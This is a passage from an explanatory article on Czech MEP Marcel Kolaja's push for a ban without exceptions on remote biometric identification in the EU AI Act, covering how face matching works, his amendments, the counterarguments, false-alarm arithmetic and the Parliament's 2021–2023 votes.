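# Marcel Kolaja's opposition to remote biometric identification in the EU AI Act

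## Remote biometric identification and Kolaja's part in the AI Act

Marcel Kolaja was a Czech Pirate Party member of the European Parliament from 2019 to 2024. He wanted the European Union to ban identifying people in public spaces by their faces or other bodily features, both live and from recordings. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, took effect in 2024 without that ban. It allows both kinds of identification under conditions, which are strictest for live use by the police.

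In the Act, remote biometric identification (RBI) means identifying people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. Most of the dispute concerns faces, but the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), the official but non-binding reading of the Act's bans, also list voice, gait and typing patterns as features an RBI system may use.

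### From a face to an alert

Face matching software turns a picture of a face into a template, which is a list of numbers, often several hundred. The European Commission gives the distance between the eyes and the length of the nose as examples of what such software captures. But in current systems a neural network produces the numbers, and no single number represents the nose. Developers train the network to produce similar lists for pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for pictures of different people.

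A police system that looks for wanted people in a street then works roughly like this:

1. Officers load photographs of the people they are looking for, and the software turns each photograph into a template. This set of wanted or missing people is the watchlist.
2. A camera films the street, and the software finds every face in the picture.
3. The software computes a template for each of those faces.
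4. It compares each new template with every template on the watchlist and gives each pair a similarity score. A common score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers, (a · b) / (|a| |b|), which reaches its maximum of 1 when they point in the same direction.
5. If a score exceeds a threshold, say 0.8, the system sends an alert. An officer compares the two pictures and decides whether to stop the person.

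Somebody has to choose the threshold. Raising it reduces false alarms but makes the system miss more of the people on the watchlist.

The software has to carry out steps 2 to 4 for everybody. If 10,000 people walk past a camera with a watchlist of 500, it makes 10,000 templates and 5 million comparisons, nearly all of them for people nobody is looking for. Engineers usually describe identification as one-to-many matching. EDRi's *Remote biometric identification* (2023), a guide from a European network of digital-rights groups, instead uses "many-to-many" for the remote kind, because searching for one person still involves scanning everyone in view.

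Police run recordings through the same software, but they often search in the other direction, starting with an unknown face in the footage and looking for it in a large database of known people.

### The definitions in the Act

The adopted Act defines an RBI system as an AI system for identifying people "without their active involvement, typically at a distance", by comparison with a reference database. The European Commission reproduces the Act's definitions in *Article 3*, a page in its online guide to the Act.

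A biometric identification system is remote if people do not take an active part in being identified, regardless of distance. The European Commission gives the example of a metro station, where surveillance cameras on the ceiling are remote but a biometric ticket gate is not, because passengers knowingly walk up to the sensor to get in. The cameras would still be remote if a sign told passengers about them, because knowing about a camera does not count as taking an active part.

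Verification is a one-to-one check that a person is who they claim to be. It falls outside RBI because, according to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles, such checks probably have only a minor impact on fundamental rights compared with systems that can process large numbers of people. The same recitals exclude systems that confirm someone's identity only to unlock a device, give access to a service or let the person into a building. Some one-to-many matching also falls outside RBI. For example, a power plant may compare the face of a worker at the entrance with a database of everyone allowed to enter, but the European Commission does not count this as remote because the worker steps up to the camera.

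Real-time remote biometric identification (RBI) captures, compares and identifies biometric data without a significant delay. Identification after a short delay still counts as real-time, so that an operator cannot avoid the rules by waiting a few minutes. All other RBI is post RBI, or retrospective identification. It uses material that existed before the search, such as stored camera footage.

The Act doesn't specify how long a "significant" delay is. According to the European Commission, a delay is significant at the latest once the person has probably left the place. If a system checks visitors as they enter a concert, that is real-time RBI. If the organisers only film the visitors, possibly with identical cameras, and somebody runs the identification software after the concert because of an incident, that is post RBI. Some cases are harder to classify. An officer who secretly photographs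 someone with a phone and submits the picture for an immediate database search may, depending on the circumstances, come under the rules for real-time use.

A publicly accessible space is a physical place open to an undetermined number of people, regardless of who owns it or whether entry requires a ticket. The recitals list shops, restaurants, stadiums, railway stations, airports, streets and parks as examples. They exclude prisons, border control, workplaces meant only for staff, and online spaces.

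### Five cases

Unlocking a phone with a face or fingerprint is verification, because the phone compares its owner's biometric data with a template on the device. EDRi explains that the data need not leave the phone and that the owner must have another way to unlock it, such as a PIN. Neither Kolaja's demand nor the Act's ban on police use of real-time remote biometric identification applies to phone unlocking.

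**A passport gate** compares the traveller's face with the picture in the passport, which is again verification. A border authority may add a check against a central database, which EDRi warns can cause separate harm. Even so, border control is not a publicly accessible space under the Act, although the airport hall in front of it is.

**A live street camera with a watchlist** is the plainest form of real-time RBI, because passers-by do nothing to take part, the comparison is immediate, and the street is public. The European Commission discusses a similar case, a police van with cameras outside a football stadium during a European Championship match. The watchlist includes suspects in serious crimes, suspected fraudsters and burglars, people of interest to the intelligence services, and vulnerable people with mental-health problems. The Commission considers this use illegal under the final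 Act because the list is not specific enough and has no link to the match, even though the police could lawfully search for some of the people on it.

A police search of protest footage a week later is post remote biometric identification (RBI), because the people in the footage have already gone home. In the Commission's version of this example, the organiser of a street protest failed to notify the city, an offence punishable by up to six months in prison in the imagined country. The police take video from street cameras and compare the faces with photographs from social media. The AI Act does not prohibit this, but it treats the software as a high-risk system, which the law permits subject to requirements.

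Other law may still prevent such a search. The European Commission took the scenario from *Glukhin v Russia*, in which the European Court of Human Rights found both retrospective and live facial recognition disproportionate, and it calls the necessity of the search "questionable" in a footnote. Kolaja wanted the Act itself to ban this kind of search.

A supermarket that scans customers for known shoplifters runs real-time remote biometric identification in a publicly accessible space. The Act's ban does not apply, because it covers only law enforcement, and a shop acting on its own account is not a law enforcement authority. If the police entrust a shopping centre with the same search, the ban applies, and looking for shoplifters fits none of its exceptions. Data protection law still gives customers some protection. The European Commission cites a Dutch supermarket that could not lawfully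 use live facial recognition against shoplifting, because it had neither its customers' explicit consent nor another legal basis.

The last three cases all involve RBI, and the software could be the same in each. The law distinguishes them by when the search is run and who runs it. Both distinctions date from the Commission's first draft.

### The Commission's proposal of April 2021

That draft dates from 21 April 2021. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), an official summary of the proposal, gives this date, as does an Amnesty International statement from the time. Kolaja's documents incorrectly give 24 April.

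The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), the proposal itself, contained a ban on real-time RBI in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement. It did not extend to post RBI or to identification by shops and other private operators. The police could also use real-time RBI where this was strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- a targeted search for particular potential victims of crime, including missing children;
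- the prevention of a terrorist attack, or of a specific and imminent danger to people's lives or physical safety;
- finding, identifying or prosecuting the suspects or perpetrators of crimes on the list for the European arrest warrant, if the crime carried a maximum sentence of at least three years in the country concerned.

A country that wanted to use these exceptions had to provide for them in national law. The police needed permission from a court or an independent authority for each use, but in urgent cases they could seek it afterwards.

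The third exception was the widest. It let the police search a crowd for the suspect in an ordinary, if serious, criminal case, and some early press coverage missed it. Biometric Update's *EU restricts law enforcement use of public biometrics with new AI rules*, relaying a Bloomberg report, mentioned only terrorist attacks, missing children and public security emergencies.

All other RBI was classed as high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems would have to meet requirements on data quality, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security. These requirements cover how well a system works and who supervises it, but not whether anyone should be scanning the street. A supplier that met them all could still sell the system to a shopping centre.

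Of the five cases, the proposal would have banned only the street camera, and only when the police used it outside the three exceptions. EDRi objected to each of these limits, and considered the omission of retrospective searches serious because these were far more common than live ones. Reclaim Your Face, a campaign against biometric surveillance, pointed out that the police could still take a picture after an event and run it through the database of Clearview AI, an American company that has collected billions of photographs of faces from the internet.

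### Kolaja's offices and later career

Kolaja is a software engineer and digital-rights activist. The *Bio* on his website lists a degree in informatics from Masaryk University in Brno and a job as a product manager just before his election. In the Parliament he belonged to Greens/EFA, the political group that the Pirate members had joined.

Kolaja could formally influence the AI Act through two committees. The internal market committee (IMCO) led the Parliament's work on the law together with the civil liberties committee. He was also opinion rapporteur for the culture and education committee (CULT), so he drafted its advice to the lead committees. His profile on the Greens/EFA website, *Marcel Kolaja*, lists him as a full member of IMCO and a substitute member of CULT. The lead committees could ignore CULT's advice, and Kolaja was not one of the two lead rapporteurs who negotiated the law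 for the Parliament. He could propose a wider ban early and vote for it later, but he could not decide what the Parliament would give up in the final talks.

Kolaja left the Parliament in July 2024 and the Czech Pirates that November. Rovensky (2025), in *Pirates on the New Wave*, names him among several dozen members who left over the new leadership and the reform of the party's statutes. In 2025 he joined Access Now, an international digital-rights organisation. His staff page there, *Marcel Kolaja*, lists him as policy and advocacy director for Europe and includes the AI Act among the laws he worked on directly. The Pirates' publications on facial recognition since November 2024 are therefore not evidence of his views, and Access Now's publications give his employer's position unless he speaks in them himself.

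## Kolaja's argument for a ban without exceptions

Kolaja made his case in pieces: an article, several press statements, eight amendments to the AI Act, and a letter he signed with 24 other members of the Parliament. Together they contain five premises:

1. People who know that cameras can identify them are less willing to protest, report or campaign.
2. RBI gives whoever runs it a power that nobody else can control.
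3. Governments will abuse exceptions, above all where courts are weak.
4. Searching recordings is as dangerous as searching a live crowd.
5. The systems make mistakes and discriminate.

In *Russia demonstrates how AI can be abused*, a post on his website, Kolaja concluded that the law should ban both real-time and retrospective remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, for everyone. The demand appears under the heading "Ban of facial recognition without exceptions".

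### The amendments of June 2022

Kolaja's amendments are his most detailed text on the subject. Parltrack's *Activities of Marcel KOLAJA related to 2021/0106(COD)*, a page in an independent database of the Parliament's work, lists eight that concern RBI. All eight change recitals, which do not themselves prohibit anything. Parltrack does not separate deleted words from new ones, so the summary below is based on comparing the amendments with the Commission's draft.

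| Recital | Commission's draft | Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | Live police use is particularly intrusive | Calls it "corrosive"; adds the power of the operator and the dangers of searching recordings |
| 19 | Ban on live police use, with three exceptions | Ban on RBI, with no exceptions |
| 20–22 | Limits on each use, authorisation, each country's choice whether to allow it | Deleted |
| 23 | The ban covers only law enforcement | Removes that limit |
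| 24 | Data protection law governs other biometric identification | Adapts the text to the wider ban |
| 33 | Inaccurate systems can discriminate, so RBI is high-risk | Adds biased design and training data; replaces "high-risk" with a ban |

Kolaja tabled these eight amendments with other MEPs. All eight appear in Parltrack's *Activities of Patrick BREYER related to 2021/0106(COD)*, and at least six appear in Parltrack's *Activities of Sergey LAGODINSKY related to 2021/0106(COD)*. Lagodinsky is a German Green from the same political group as Kolaja. The amendments therefore show what Kolaja supported, but not who worded them.

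Lagodinsky also tabled the changes needed in Article 5, which contains the bans. One amendment would ban the development, sale and use of RBI in publicly accessible spaces, including online, three would delete the exceptions, and four would delete the rules on authorisation. The only Article 5 amendments on Kolaja's list concern emotion recognition and the monitoring of minors during exams.

Kolaja also pursued the ban through the European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Culture and Education* (2022), which names him as rapporteur. His party's press release of March 2022 described a ban on facial recognition in publicly accessible places as one of his proposals for that opinion, so he did not necessarily want the ban only in the recitals.

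### Deterrence and power

The Commission had already accepted part of the first premise. In its draft of recital 18, it wrote that police use of live biometric identification may "evoke a feeling of constant surveillance" and indirectly discourage people from assembling. The amendment calls that feeling "justifiable". *Vote today, to stop a future of biometric mass surveillance in Europe!* (Breyer, Vitanov, Ernst and colleagues, 2021), a letter, makes the same point and cites the EU's data protection authorities, who had called for a general ban on recognising people in public because of its effect on free expression, assembly and movement.

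Neither Kolaja nor his co-signatories cite figures on how many people avoid protests because of facial recognition. Almost everyone accepts that constant identification would deter people, but they disagree about whether occasional, authorised searches would.

Asress Adimi Gikay, a law lecturer at Brunel University London, argues in *Is it necessary for the EU to prohibit the real-time use* that real-time biometric identification systems would change little. He points out that many countries already have cameras everywhere, that police often get the footage without a warrant, and that companies already collect vast amounts of personal data. He wrote the post about two years after the Commission's proposal, and published a longer case for regulating live facial recognition step by step in the *Cambridge Law Journal* in November 2023.

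But without matching software, a person has to recognise each face on camera, which limits how many people the police can follow. RBI removes most of that limit. In Patrick Breyer's 2024 press release *Pirates: AI Act fails to protect citizens' rights*, Kolaja described the result as cameras that can record "who has been where, when, and with whom". The comparison with companies is an even weaker objection to Kolaja, because the ban he wanted would have applied to companies too.

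Rare use could also deter more people than it scans, because someone at a demonstration cannot tell whether the camera overhead is running an authorised search. A total ban would leave a similar doubt, since they couldn't tell whether the police were obeying it.

The second premise, in the same recital, is that RBI gives anyone who deploys it "a position of uncontrollable power". The Commission's draft did contain controls. Whoever authorised a search had to be satisfied, on objective evidence, that it was necessary and proportionate, and the police had to limit it in time, place and the people sought. The amendments remove these controls, which is consistent with a total ban, but do not explain why they would fail. The letter is hardly more specific, dismissing the procedural conditions proposed by the centre-right European People's Party as a "fig leaf".

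A later case in Berlin supports the premise better than Kolaja did. In spring 2024, media reports revealed that the city's prosecutors had used covert cameras in several investigations to identify people from a distance. Berlin's data protection authority, BlnBDI (2025), said that the legal basis neither specifically covered such systems nor met constitutional requirements. It warned the prosecutors that using the system again would break data protection law. People who don't know that a hidden camera has scanned them can hardly complain. Still, the authority examined the practice and objected to it, so the power was not beyond all control, although that control came late and depended on journalists.

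### Exceptions and the governments that would use them

Most of Kolaja's own words concern the third premise. On 15 March 2022, three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, he presented his priorities for the AI Act to the culture committee. The statement appears in the European Pirates' *Russian regime is abusing facial recognition systems to detect protesters* (2022), and Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Marcel Kolaja calls for a ban on facial recognition* (2022) reported it the next day. He said that "we must not give a blank check to any European government" that might use the technology to track and persecute its own citizens.

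As evidence, the press release described how Russian authorities used facial recognition to identify people at anti-war demonstrations and, before that, activists and journalists involved in rallies for the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. Kolaja himself pointed to Pegasus, spyware that takes over a phone. He said the affair had shown how eager the Polish and Hungarian governments were to spy on journalists and opposition politicians.

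Neither example involves an EU government abusing an exception for RBI. Russia shows what a government can do with the technology, but it is not subject to EU law. Pegasus shows that some EU governments were willing to spy on critics, though by other means. It also raises doubt about whether Kolaja's ban would work, because a government that breaks the rules on spyware might also break a ban on facial recognition. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so a ban in the AI Act might not have covered the uses he feared most.

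The best reply is that an exception gives a government a lawful reason to buy the cameras, connect them and train officers. After that, the government can search for a critic instead of a kidnapper just by changing the photograph on the watchlist. An account from Moscow on Patrick Breyer's website illustrates the problem. Many apartment blocks there installed face-scanning locks for the residents' convenience, but the locks also send their pictures to a central data centre. The authorities can use those pictures to find which building an anonymous protester lives in.

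The strength of the courts matters because the Commission's draft relied on them to refuse improper requests. In *The AI Act from the CULT perspective*, an article written before he presented his draft opinion, Kolaja worried especially about facial recognition in countries "where the independence of the judicial branch is at stake". His example was Hungary, which he said had persecuted journalists in the name of national security for questioning its handling of the pandemic. Hungary's 2025 law on facial recognition makes his choice of country look prescient.

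However, the article greatly overstates how much the proposal exempted. Kolaja wrote that the bans on manipulative AI and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities did not apply to public authorities acting for public security within EU law, and that authorities could therefore monitor people's location, private messages and social media. In the published proposal, those two bans had no exception for public authorities, and the ban on social scoring was aimed specifically at them. Only the ban on live police RBI had exceptions, so his objection to exceptions still applies there. Kolaja may have been describing a draft that leaked before publication.

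His premise also doesn't explain why a country with strong courts should give up the exceptions. The Berlin case helps him here, as does *Remote biometric identification is a colonial boomerang* by AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group that opposes the technology. It lists Sweden, France and Slovenia among the countries where police used biometric recognition before asking for permission. If its examples are right, the problem extends well beyond Hungary and Poland.

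### Recordings as a "surveillance time machine"

Post RBI lets the police pick someone today and look for that person in footage from last month. The amended recital 18 calls this a "surveillance time machine" that could track movements and social contacts "stretching back an indeterminate period into the past". According to Reclaim Your Face's *Parliament calls loud and clear for a ban on biometric mass surveillance*, authorities could use it to identify people such as journalists and those seeking reproductive healthcare.

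The Commission treated live use as worse because a live alert can lead officers to stop someone within minutes, with little chance to check the match or correct a mistake. Gikay agrees, and mentions missed flights, wrongful arrests and long interrogations. With a recording, investigators have time to compare the pictures properly and look for other evidence before they approach anyone.

Kolaja and his co-signatories did not answer this. Their version of recital 18 appears to delete the Commission's sentence about immediate effects, and describes the risks of post RBI as "different but equally problematic". It is easier to defend the claim that the risks are different than the claim that they are equally problematic.

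A stronger argument for covering recordings is that a ban on live use alone would be easy to avoid. Biometric Update's *Recommendations on remote biometric identification from CDT Europe* attributes this argument to the Brussels branch of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT Europe), an American digital-rights organisation. CDT Europe calls the distinction between live and later use "arbitrary" because police could stockpile pictures of faces and identify the people afterwards. *A limited ban on biometric surveillance undermines its own potential* (2022), a speech by the Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom, also warns that limiting the ban to live use would undermine the protection.

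This shows that the law needs a different dividing line, but not necessarily that it should ban every search of a recording. CDT Europe wanted to ban untargeted scanning, which it distinguished from an officer photographing a particular suspect and having that one picture checked.

Lagodinsky had tried something similar in the legal affairs committee in March 2022. He proposed redefining "real-time" as identification on a continuous or large scale, "without limitation to a particular past incident". Police could then apparently have searched the footage of one robbery without falling under the stricter rules. Three months later he tabled the full ban. Another way to shorten the "indeterminate period" would be to strictly limit how long operators may keep footage. Kolaja's amendments contain neither idea.

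### False alarms and bias

The 2021 letter, which Kolaja signed, claims "false alarm rates of up to 99%". Breyer gives almost the same figure in European Pirates' *Historic vote* (2023). But Kolaja's own statement in the 2023 press release covers emotion recognition and social scoring and doesn't mention false alarms.

The figure is possible even with software that rarely makes mistakes, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera and 10 of them are wanted. The system recognises 90% of the wanted people and wrongly matches 0.1% of everyone else.

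- Correct alerts: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- False alerts: 99,990 × 0.001 ≈ 100
- Share of alerts that are false: 100 / (100 + 9) ≈ 92%

About 92% of the system's alerts are wrong, even though it correctly classifies 99.9% of the people who pass. People who aren't wanted outnumber those who are by 10,000 to one, so even a tiny error rate among them produces more false alerts than correct ones. If only one wanted person is in the crowd, the expected number of correct alerts falls to 0.9 and the share of false alerts rises to 99%.

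Breyer's figure is therefore plausible as the share of alerts that are false. It does not mean that the software misidentifies 99 out of 100 faces, although Greens/EFA's *European Parliament votes for ban on biometric mass surveillance* (2021) makes that misreading more likely by changing the phrase to "error rates of up to 99%". The letter itself correctly explains that false alerts can far outnumber correct ones even if the false-positive rate is small.

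The German police tested facial recognition at Berlin's Südkreuz station in 2017 and 2018. The Austrian newspaper Kurier gives a hit rate of 80% and a false-match rate of 0.1%. With 179,000 travellers a day, that would mean 179 unfounded police checks if officers acted on every alert. In practice they would compare the two pictures first and discard some. For 99% of the alerts to be false, the system would have to find fewer than two wanted people a day. The German weekly Jungle World, citing the interior ministry, reported a hit rate of 70%.

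Those results are eight years old, and the software has become more reliable. The next table repeats the invented example with lower false-match rates and the same 90% hit rate.

| False-match rate | False alerts | False share, 10 wanted people | False share, 1 wanted person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 92% | 99% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 53% | 92% |
| 0.001% | 1 | 10% | 53% |

If enough wanted people pass the camera, a hundredfold improvement turns a system whose alerts are nearly always wrong into one whose alerts are usually right. The 99% figure can therefore change as facial recognition improves, which makes it a poor basis for a permanent ban.

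Discrimination is also partly a matter of accuracy. The letter notes that facial recognition has been significantly less accurate for some groups, such as African American women, and links to a 2019 study by NIST, the American standards institute. Gikay mentions a Black man in New Jersey who spent eleven days in jail after a false match. Gikay proposes removing bias from the systems before anyone deploys them and holding the police to standards that outsiders can audit.

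Besides measurement errors, the amended recital 33 lists "conscious or subconscious design decisions" and training data that reinforce existing inequalities as sources of bias. Even software with equal error rates could burden some groups more if the police put most of the cameras in those groups' neighbourhoods or most of those groups' members on the watchlist. Gikay concedes that biased policing could lead to discriminatory use. Kolaja spoke about discrimination by skin colour, origin and disability in the European Pirates' *AI Act* (2022), but in the context of emotion recognition.

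Better accuracy would weaken only part of his argument. It would not weaken the first four premises and would strengthen some of them, because a government that wants to persecute protesters benefits from software that never confuses them with anyone else, and a flawless system would record everybody's movements more completely. The weak point is recital 33, which bases the ban on inaccuracy and bias. Anyone who accepts that reasoning could ask to lift the ban once the systems pass a test for both.

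### The case for exceptions

Gikay agrees with Kolaja about most of the dangers but not about the remedy. In his view, the law may restrict fundamental rights for a clear and legitimate purpose if the restriction is necessary and proportionate and a court or independent body reviews it. He thinks the Commission's draft met this standard because it named a few purposes, put the burden of justification on the police and required authorisation. He argues that a total ban would give up the benefits in exceptional cases while changing little about surveillance in general. On the law-enforcement side, *Remote biometric identification and emotion recognition in the context of law enforcement*, an article in the criminal-law journal eucrim, more bluntly calls the Parliament's approach flawed.

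Kolaja's side can reply that the exceptions limited the purposes of a search but not the number of people scanned. The 2021 letter argues that the EU's Court of Justice has consistently struck down indiscriminate bulk processing of personal data. This proportionality objection is serious, but it would have to be weighed against the purpose of each search, and the three purposes differ considerably.

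**Named suspects** are the weakest ground for an exception. The Commission's list covered 32 types of crime, and the Commission itself acknowledged in recital 19 that live RBI would be necessary for them "to highly varying degrees". In a large city, somebody is always wanted for one of these crimes, so the police would usually have a reason to apply for authorisation. Authorisation is supposed to prevent routine use, and judges do now decide on real requests. The danovky.cz article *Face recognition at airports gets green light from High Court* reports one that a Prague court approved. But urgent searches could begin without authorisation, and Kolaja's worry about weak courts applies fully here.

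The letter claims that there is "not a single example" of live biometric surveillance preventing an imminent attack. AlgorithmWatch adds that numerous studies found no effect on crime or safety, though it allows for some exceptions. This counts against promises that the technology will make cities safer. It is weaker evidence about whether the technology could help police act on a specific warning, such as that a known person is on the way to a particular station. Such warnings are rare, and live searches had been far less common than retrospective ones, so the lack of successes by 2021 proves little.

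A missing child is the hardest case for Kolaja's argument. The child is a potential victim, officers need only one photograph on the watchlist, and they can end the search when they find the child. False alarms are also much less of a problem. In the example above, a false-match rate of 0.1% per passer-by with a watchlist of 500 corresponds to about 2 false matches per million comparisons, if the comparisons are independent. With one child on the list, 100,000 passers-by would produce about 0.2 false alerts, and a mistake would usually mean that an officer takes a second look at a child.

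Kolaja's amendments delete this exception along with the others, without giving a separate reason. His warning about loopholes suggests one, which is that cameras that can find a missing child can find a protester the next day. This concern applies however good the reason for the first search was. But parents would have to accept a real loss now to prevent an abuse that may never happen in their country, and Kolaja did not make the case to them for doing so.

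## The campaign for a ban and the Parliament's 2023 position

Kolaja shared his demand with a Europe-wide campaign, and by 2023 a large majority of the Parliament had also voted for "a ban". But people used that word for at least three different rules:

| RBI in publicly accessible spaces | Kolaja and Reclaim Your Face | Parliament, June 2023 | Commission, April 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live, by police | Ban | Ban | Ban with three exceptions |
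| Live, by shops and other private operators | Ban | Ban | No ban, high-risk |
| On recordings, by police | Ban | Ban, except for certain serious crimes with a court's prior approval | No ban, high-risk |
| On recordings, by private operators | Ban | Ban | No ban, high-risk |

The Parliament's version differs from Kolaja's mainly in the third row.

### The campaign and its wording

Reclaim Your Face's *The future of our fight against biometric mass surveillance* (2024) lists four members of the European Parliament as supporters of the campaign: Kolaja, Breyer, and two members of the Left group, Anne-Sophie Pelletier and Kateřina Konečná. It also lists the Czech and German Pirate parties. Digital-rights groups, including EDRi and Kolaja's later employer, Access Now, lead the campaign.

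In May 2022, 53 organisations wrote to the members of the Parliament. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Members of the European Parliament could protect us from biometric surveillance*, they wanted the AI Act's ban to apply to companies as well as authorities and to recordings as well as live video, and they wanted its exceptions deleted. The amendments Kolaja and his colleagues tabled the following month make the same three changes to the recitals.

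Some of the wording also matches. The organisations wrote that RBI "undermines the essence of our rights to privacy and data protection", and the amended recital 33 states that these systems "undermine the essence of fundamental rights". The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights allows restrictions on rights only if they respect their "essence". If a technology destroys the essence of a right, no purpose can justify it, and there is no need to weigh one exception against another. A lawyer arguing for a total ban would probably choose that word anyway, so the match doesn't prove that anyone copied the letter.

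The campaign's main slogan is less precise than its letter. Reclaim Your Face uses "biometric mass surveillance" for monitoring people through their biometric data "in an untargeted or arbitrarily-targeted way". The term can include systems that don't identify anyone, such as cameras that guess people's moods. It's unclear whether it includes a search of one station's recordings for one murder suspect, because the police have a definite target but the software still has to scan everybody in the footage.

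Greens/EFA ran its own campaign under the same slogan. The group's *Fighting for a ban on biometric mass surveillance in public spaces* asks for a ban on "indiscriminate" surveillance, meaning cameras that identify people, follow them, or monitor their moods or movements in streets, at demonstrations or at events. Verification, such as unlocking a phone with one's face, would stay legal. The group also published a map of RBI systems in the EU and a browser game in which the player tries to avoid surveillance in public places.

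Kolaja took part in this campaign as the group's expert on the AI Act. Greens/EFA's *Stop Biometric Surveillance* (2022), the programme for an event in Milan on 10 May 2022, gave him fifteen minutes for "an insider look at the AI Act". Two campaigners from the Hermes Center, an Italian member of Reclaim Your Face, were to speak after him. The programme also linked to his post about Russia, in which he discussed recordings more clearly than his group did on its campaign page.

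### The resolution of October 2021

In October 2020, Kolaja voted against three of the Parliament's reports on AI, which dealt with ethics, liability and intellectual property. He called the Parliament's position disappointing, in part because it did not deal properly with mass surveillance.

He had more influence on a fourth report, about the use of AI by police and courts, because he was the rapporteur for IMCO's opinion on it. Parltrack's *Activities of Marcel KOLAJA related to 2020/2016(INI)* lists twelve amendments he proposed to the draft opinion. The entry for paragraph 6 runs the old and new wording together, but both versions contain a request to the Commission for a ban. One covers "facial recognition technologies in public spaces", automated behaviour detection and the profiling of people at borders. The other, probably the replacement, covers "biometric detection and recognition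 for mass surveillance", autonomous weapons, mass scoring of citizens and predictive policing.

Kolaja also wanted the opinion to mention that data protection authorities, in the EU countries where information was available, had concluded that the use of facial recognition broke data protection law and had no legal basis. Two years later, he pointed to Russia to support his argument.

On 6 October 2021 the Parliament adopted the resolution by 377 votes to 248, with 62 abstentions. Such resolutions are not binding; the Parliament uses them to tell the Commission and the national governments what it wants. Greens/EFA announced a vote "for ban on biometric mass surveillance", while the law firm DLA Piper wrongly wrote that the resolution itself banned the police from using facial recognition in public.

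What it wanted was also more complicated than a ban. According to Parltrack, members asked for:

- a permanent ban on automatically recognising other features in public spaces, such as gait, fingerprints, DNA and voice;
- a moratorium on police facial recognition for identification, except to identify victims of crime, until technical standards fully respect fundamental rights;
- a ban on private facial recognition databases such as Clearview AI's;
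- a ban on any biometric processing for law enforcement that leads to mass surveillance in publicly accessible areas.

The resolution is therefore stricter on gait recognition than on facial recognition. The moratorium would end once the technology met a standard, whereas Kolaja's demand had no end date. The last item is closest to his position, but it applies only to law enforcement, and whether it covers recordings depends on what counts as mass surveillance. Greens/EFA said that facial surveillance "has nothing to do with targeted searches", which suggests that the group considered the two separate.

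### A ban missing from Kolaja's own opinion

Kolaja became CULT's rapporteur for the AI Act in July 2021. In a 2022 article about the draft he was preparing, he listed prohibited practices among its subjects.

CULT adopted the opinion on 15 June 2022 by 24 votes to 0. Its introduction, written in Kolaja's name, still proposes to ban RBI in publicly accessible places, citing the dangers to investigative journalists, activists and politicians. It presents this as a follow-up to the resolution of October 2021, although a general ban would also have applied to companies. But none of the opinion's amendments changes Article 5, which contains the bans, and the amended recital 33 repeats that both live and post RBI "should be classified as high-risk".

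Near the end of a press release about exam monitoring, published on the day of the vote, European Pirates explained that most of the shadow rapporteurs, who negotiate such texts for the other political groups, considered Article 5 outside the scope of the opinion. The negotiators therefore left it to the lead committees. The opinion's introduction was probably kept from Kolaja's draft. It also says the opinion extends the ban on social scoring to private companies, which the amendments don't do either.

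Scope can't be the whole explanation, because the committee also amended many provisions that have little to do with culture or education. It added telecommunications to the list of critical infrastructure and changed who could attend meetings of the planned European AI board. It also extended the definition of a publicly accessible space to virtual places, which matters mainly for RBI. More likely, a ban on police use would have split the committee. Eight of the 24 votes for the opinion came from the European People's Party, which favoured exceptions, and three came from groups further to the right.

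The European Parliament's minutes, *Πρακτικά* (2022), give an idea of how much Kolaja had to negotiate. Members tabled 270 amendments. The committee adopted 55 and rejected 154, and members withdrew the other 61.

Kolaja's list of the organisations that gave him input includes Access Now and EDRi, as well as the technology company Huawei. The list doesn't record what any of them said about facial recognition.

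The lead committees had the decisive text, which limited the effect of the setback in CULT. Their rapporteurs' draft of April 2022 added a ban on predicting whether an individual will commit a crime, but it did not contain the full ban on RBI. Access Now's *EU Parliament's Draft Of AI Act* criticised the draft for leaving out other bans, such as one on emotion recognition. By the time CULT voted, Kolaja, Breyer, Lagodinsky and others had tabled their amendments in the lead committees. Breyer wrote in *Biometric mass surveillance* that his group had made sure the committees would consider "a strong ban".

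### The votes of May and June 2023

On 11 May 2023, the lead committees supported the ban by 57 votes to 36, with 10 abstentions, according to the European Pirates. They approved the whole draft by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions (The Verge's *EU AI Act draft approved prohibitions surveillance predictive policing* also covered the draft). The ban drew much more opposition than the rest of the law. Biometric Update's *EU committee passes AI bill on for plenary vote* reported that conservatives had held out to the end for wording that would give governments and businesses more access to biometrics.

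The full Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. The Commission had proposed banning live RBI "for the purpose of law enforcement", with three exceptions. The Parliament deleted both that phrase and the exceptions, so that Article 5 in its version prohibited "the use of ‘real-time’ remote biometric identification systems in publicly accessible spaces". This extended the ban to all other users, including shops and stadiums.

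Members also added a ban on using post RBI systems to analyse "recorded footage of publicly accessible spaces". The police could still use these systems if a court had authorised it beforehand and it was "strictly necessary for the targeted search connected to a specific serious criminal offense" that had already taken place.

The adopted recital 18 warns that RBI gives those who deploy it "a position of uncontrollable power", a phrase from the amendments that Kolaja had co-signed. Parliament did not adopt another phrase from those amendments, "surveillance time machine".

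The European People's Party tried to restore exceptions for live police use, similar to those in the Commission's draft, but the plenary rejected them. Improve the News' *EU to Consider AI Facial Recognition Ban* summarizes the case for such exceptions: lawmakers should not deprive the police of a valuable tool because a new technology has flaws. This objection is fair only if the ban is based on error rates.

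The Pirates lost another vote that day, on a proposal to ban automated behavioural surveillance, in which software monitors people in public and reports conduct it classes as abnormal. This differs from RBI because the software doesn't need to identify anyone. The proposal failed by 277 votes to 306, with 38 abstentions. France had just legalised a trial of such software for the 2024 Olympics. In the press release that reported the defeat, Mikuláš Peksa, who chaired the European Pirates, nevertheless praised the Parliament for banning the recognition of people's behaviour in public spaces.

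### How Kolaja and Breyer reacted

Kolaja began his comment on the committee vote in May by calling the prohibition of "real-time facial recognition systems" one of the main achievements of the compromise, along with the ban on social scoring and the rules for exam monitoring. Most of the statement was about exams.

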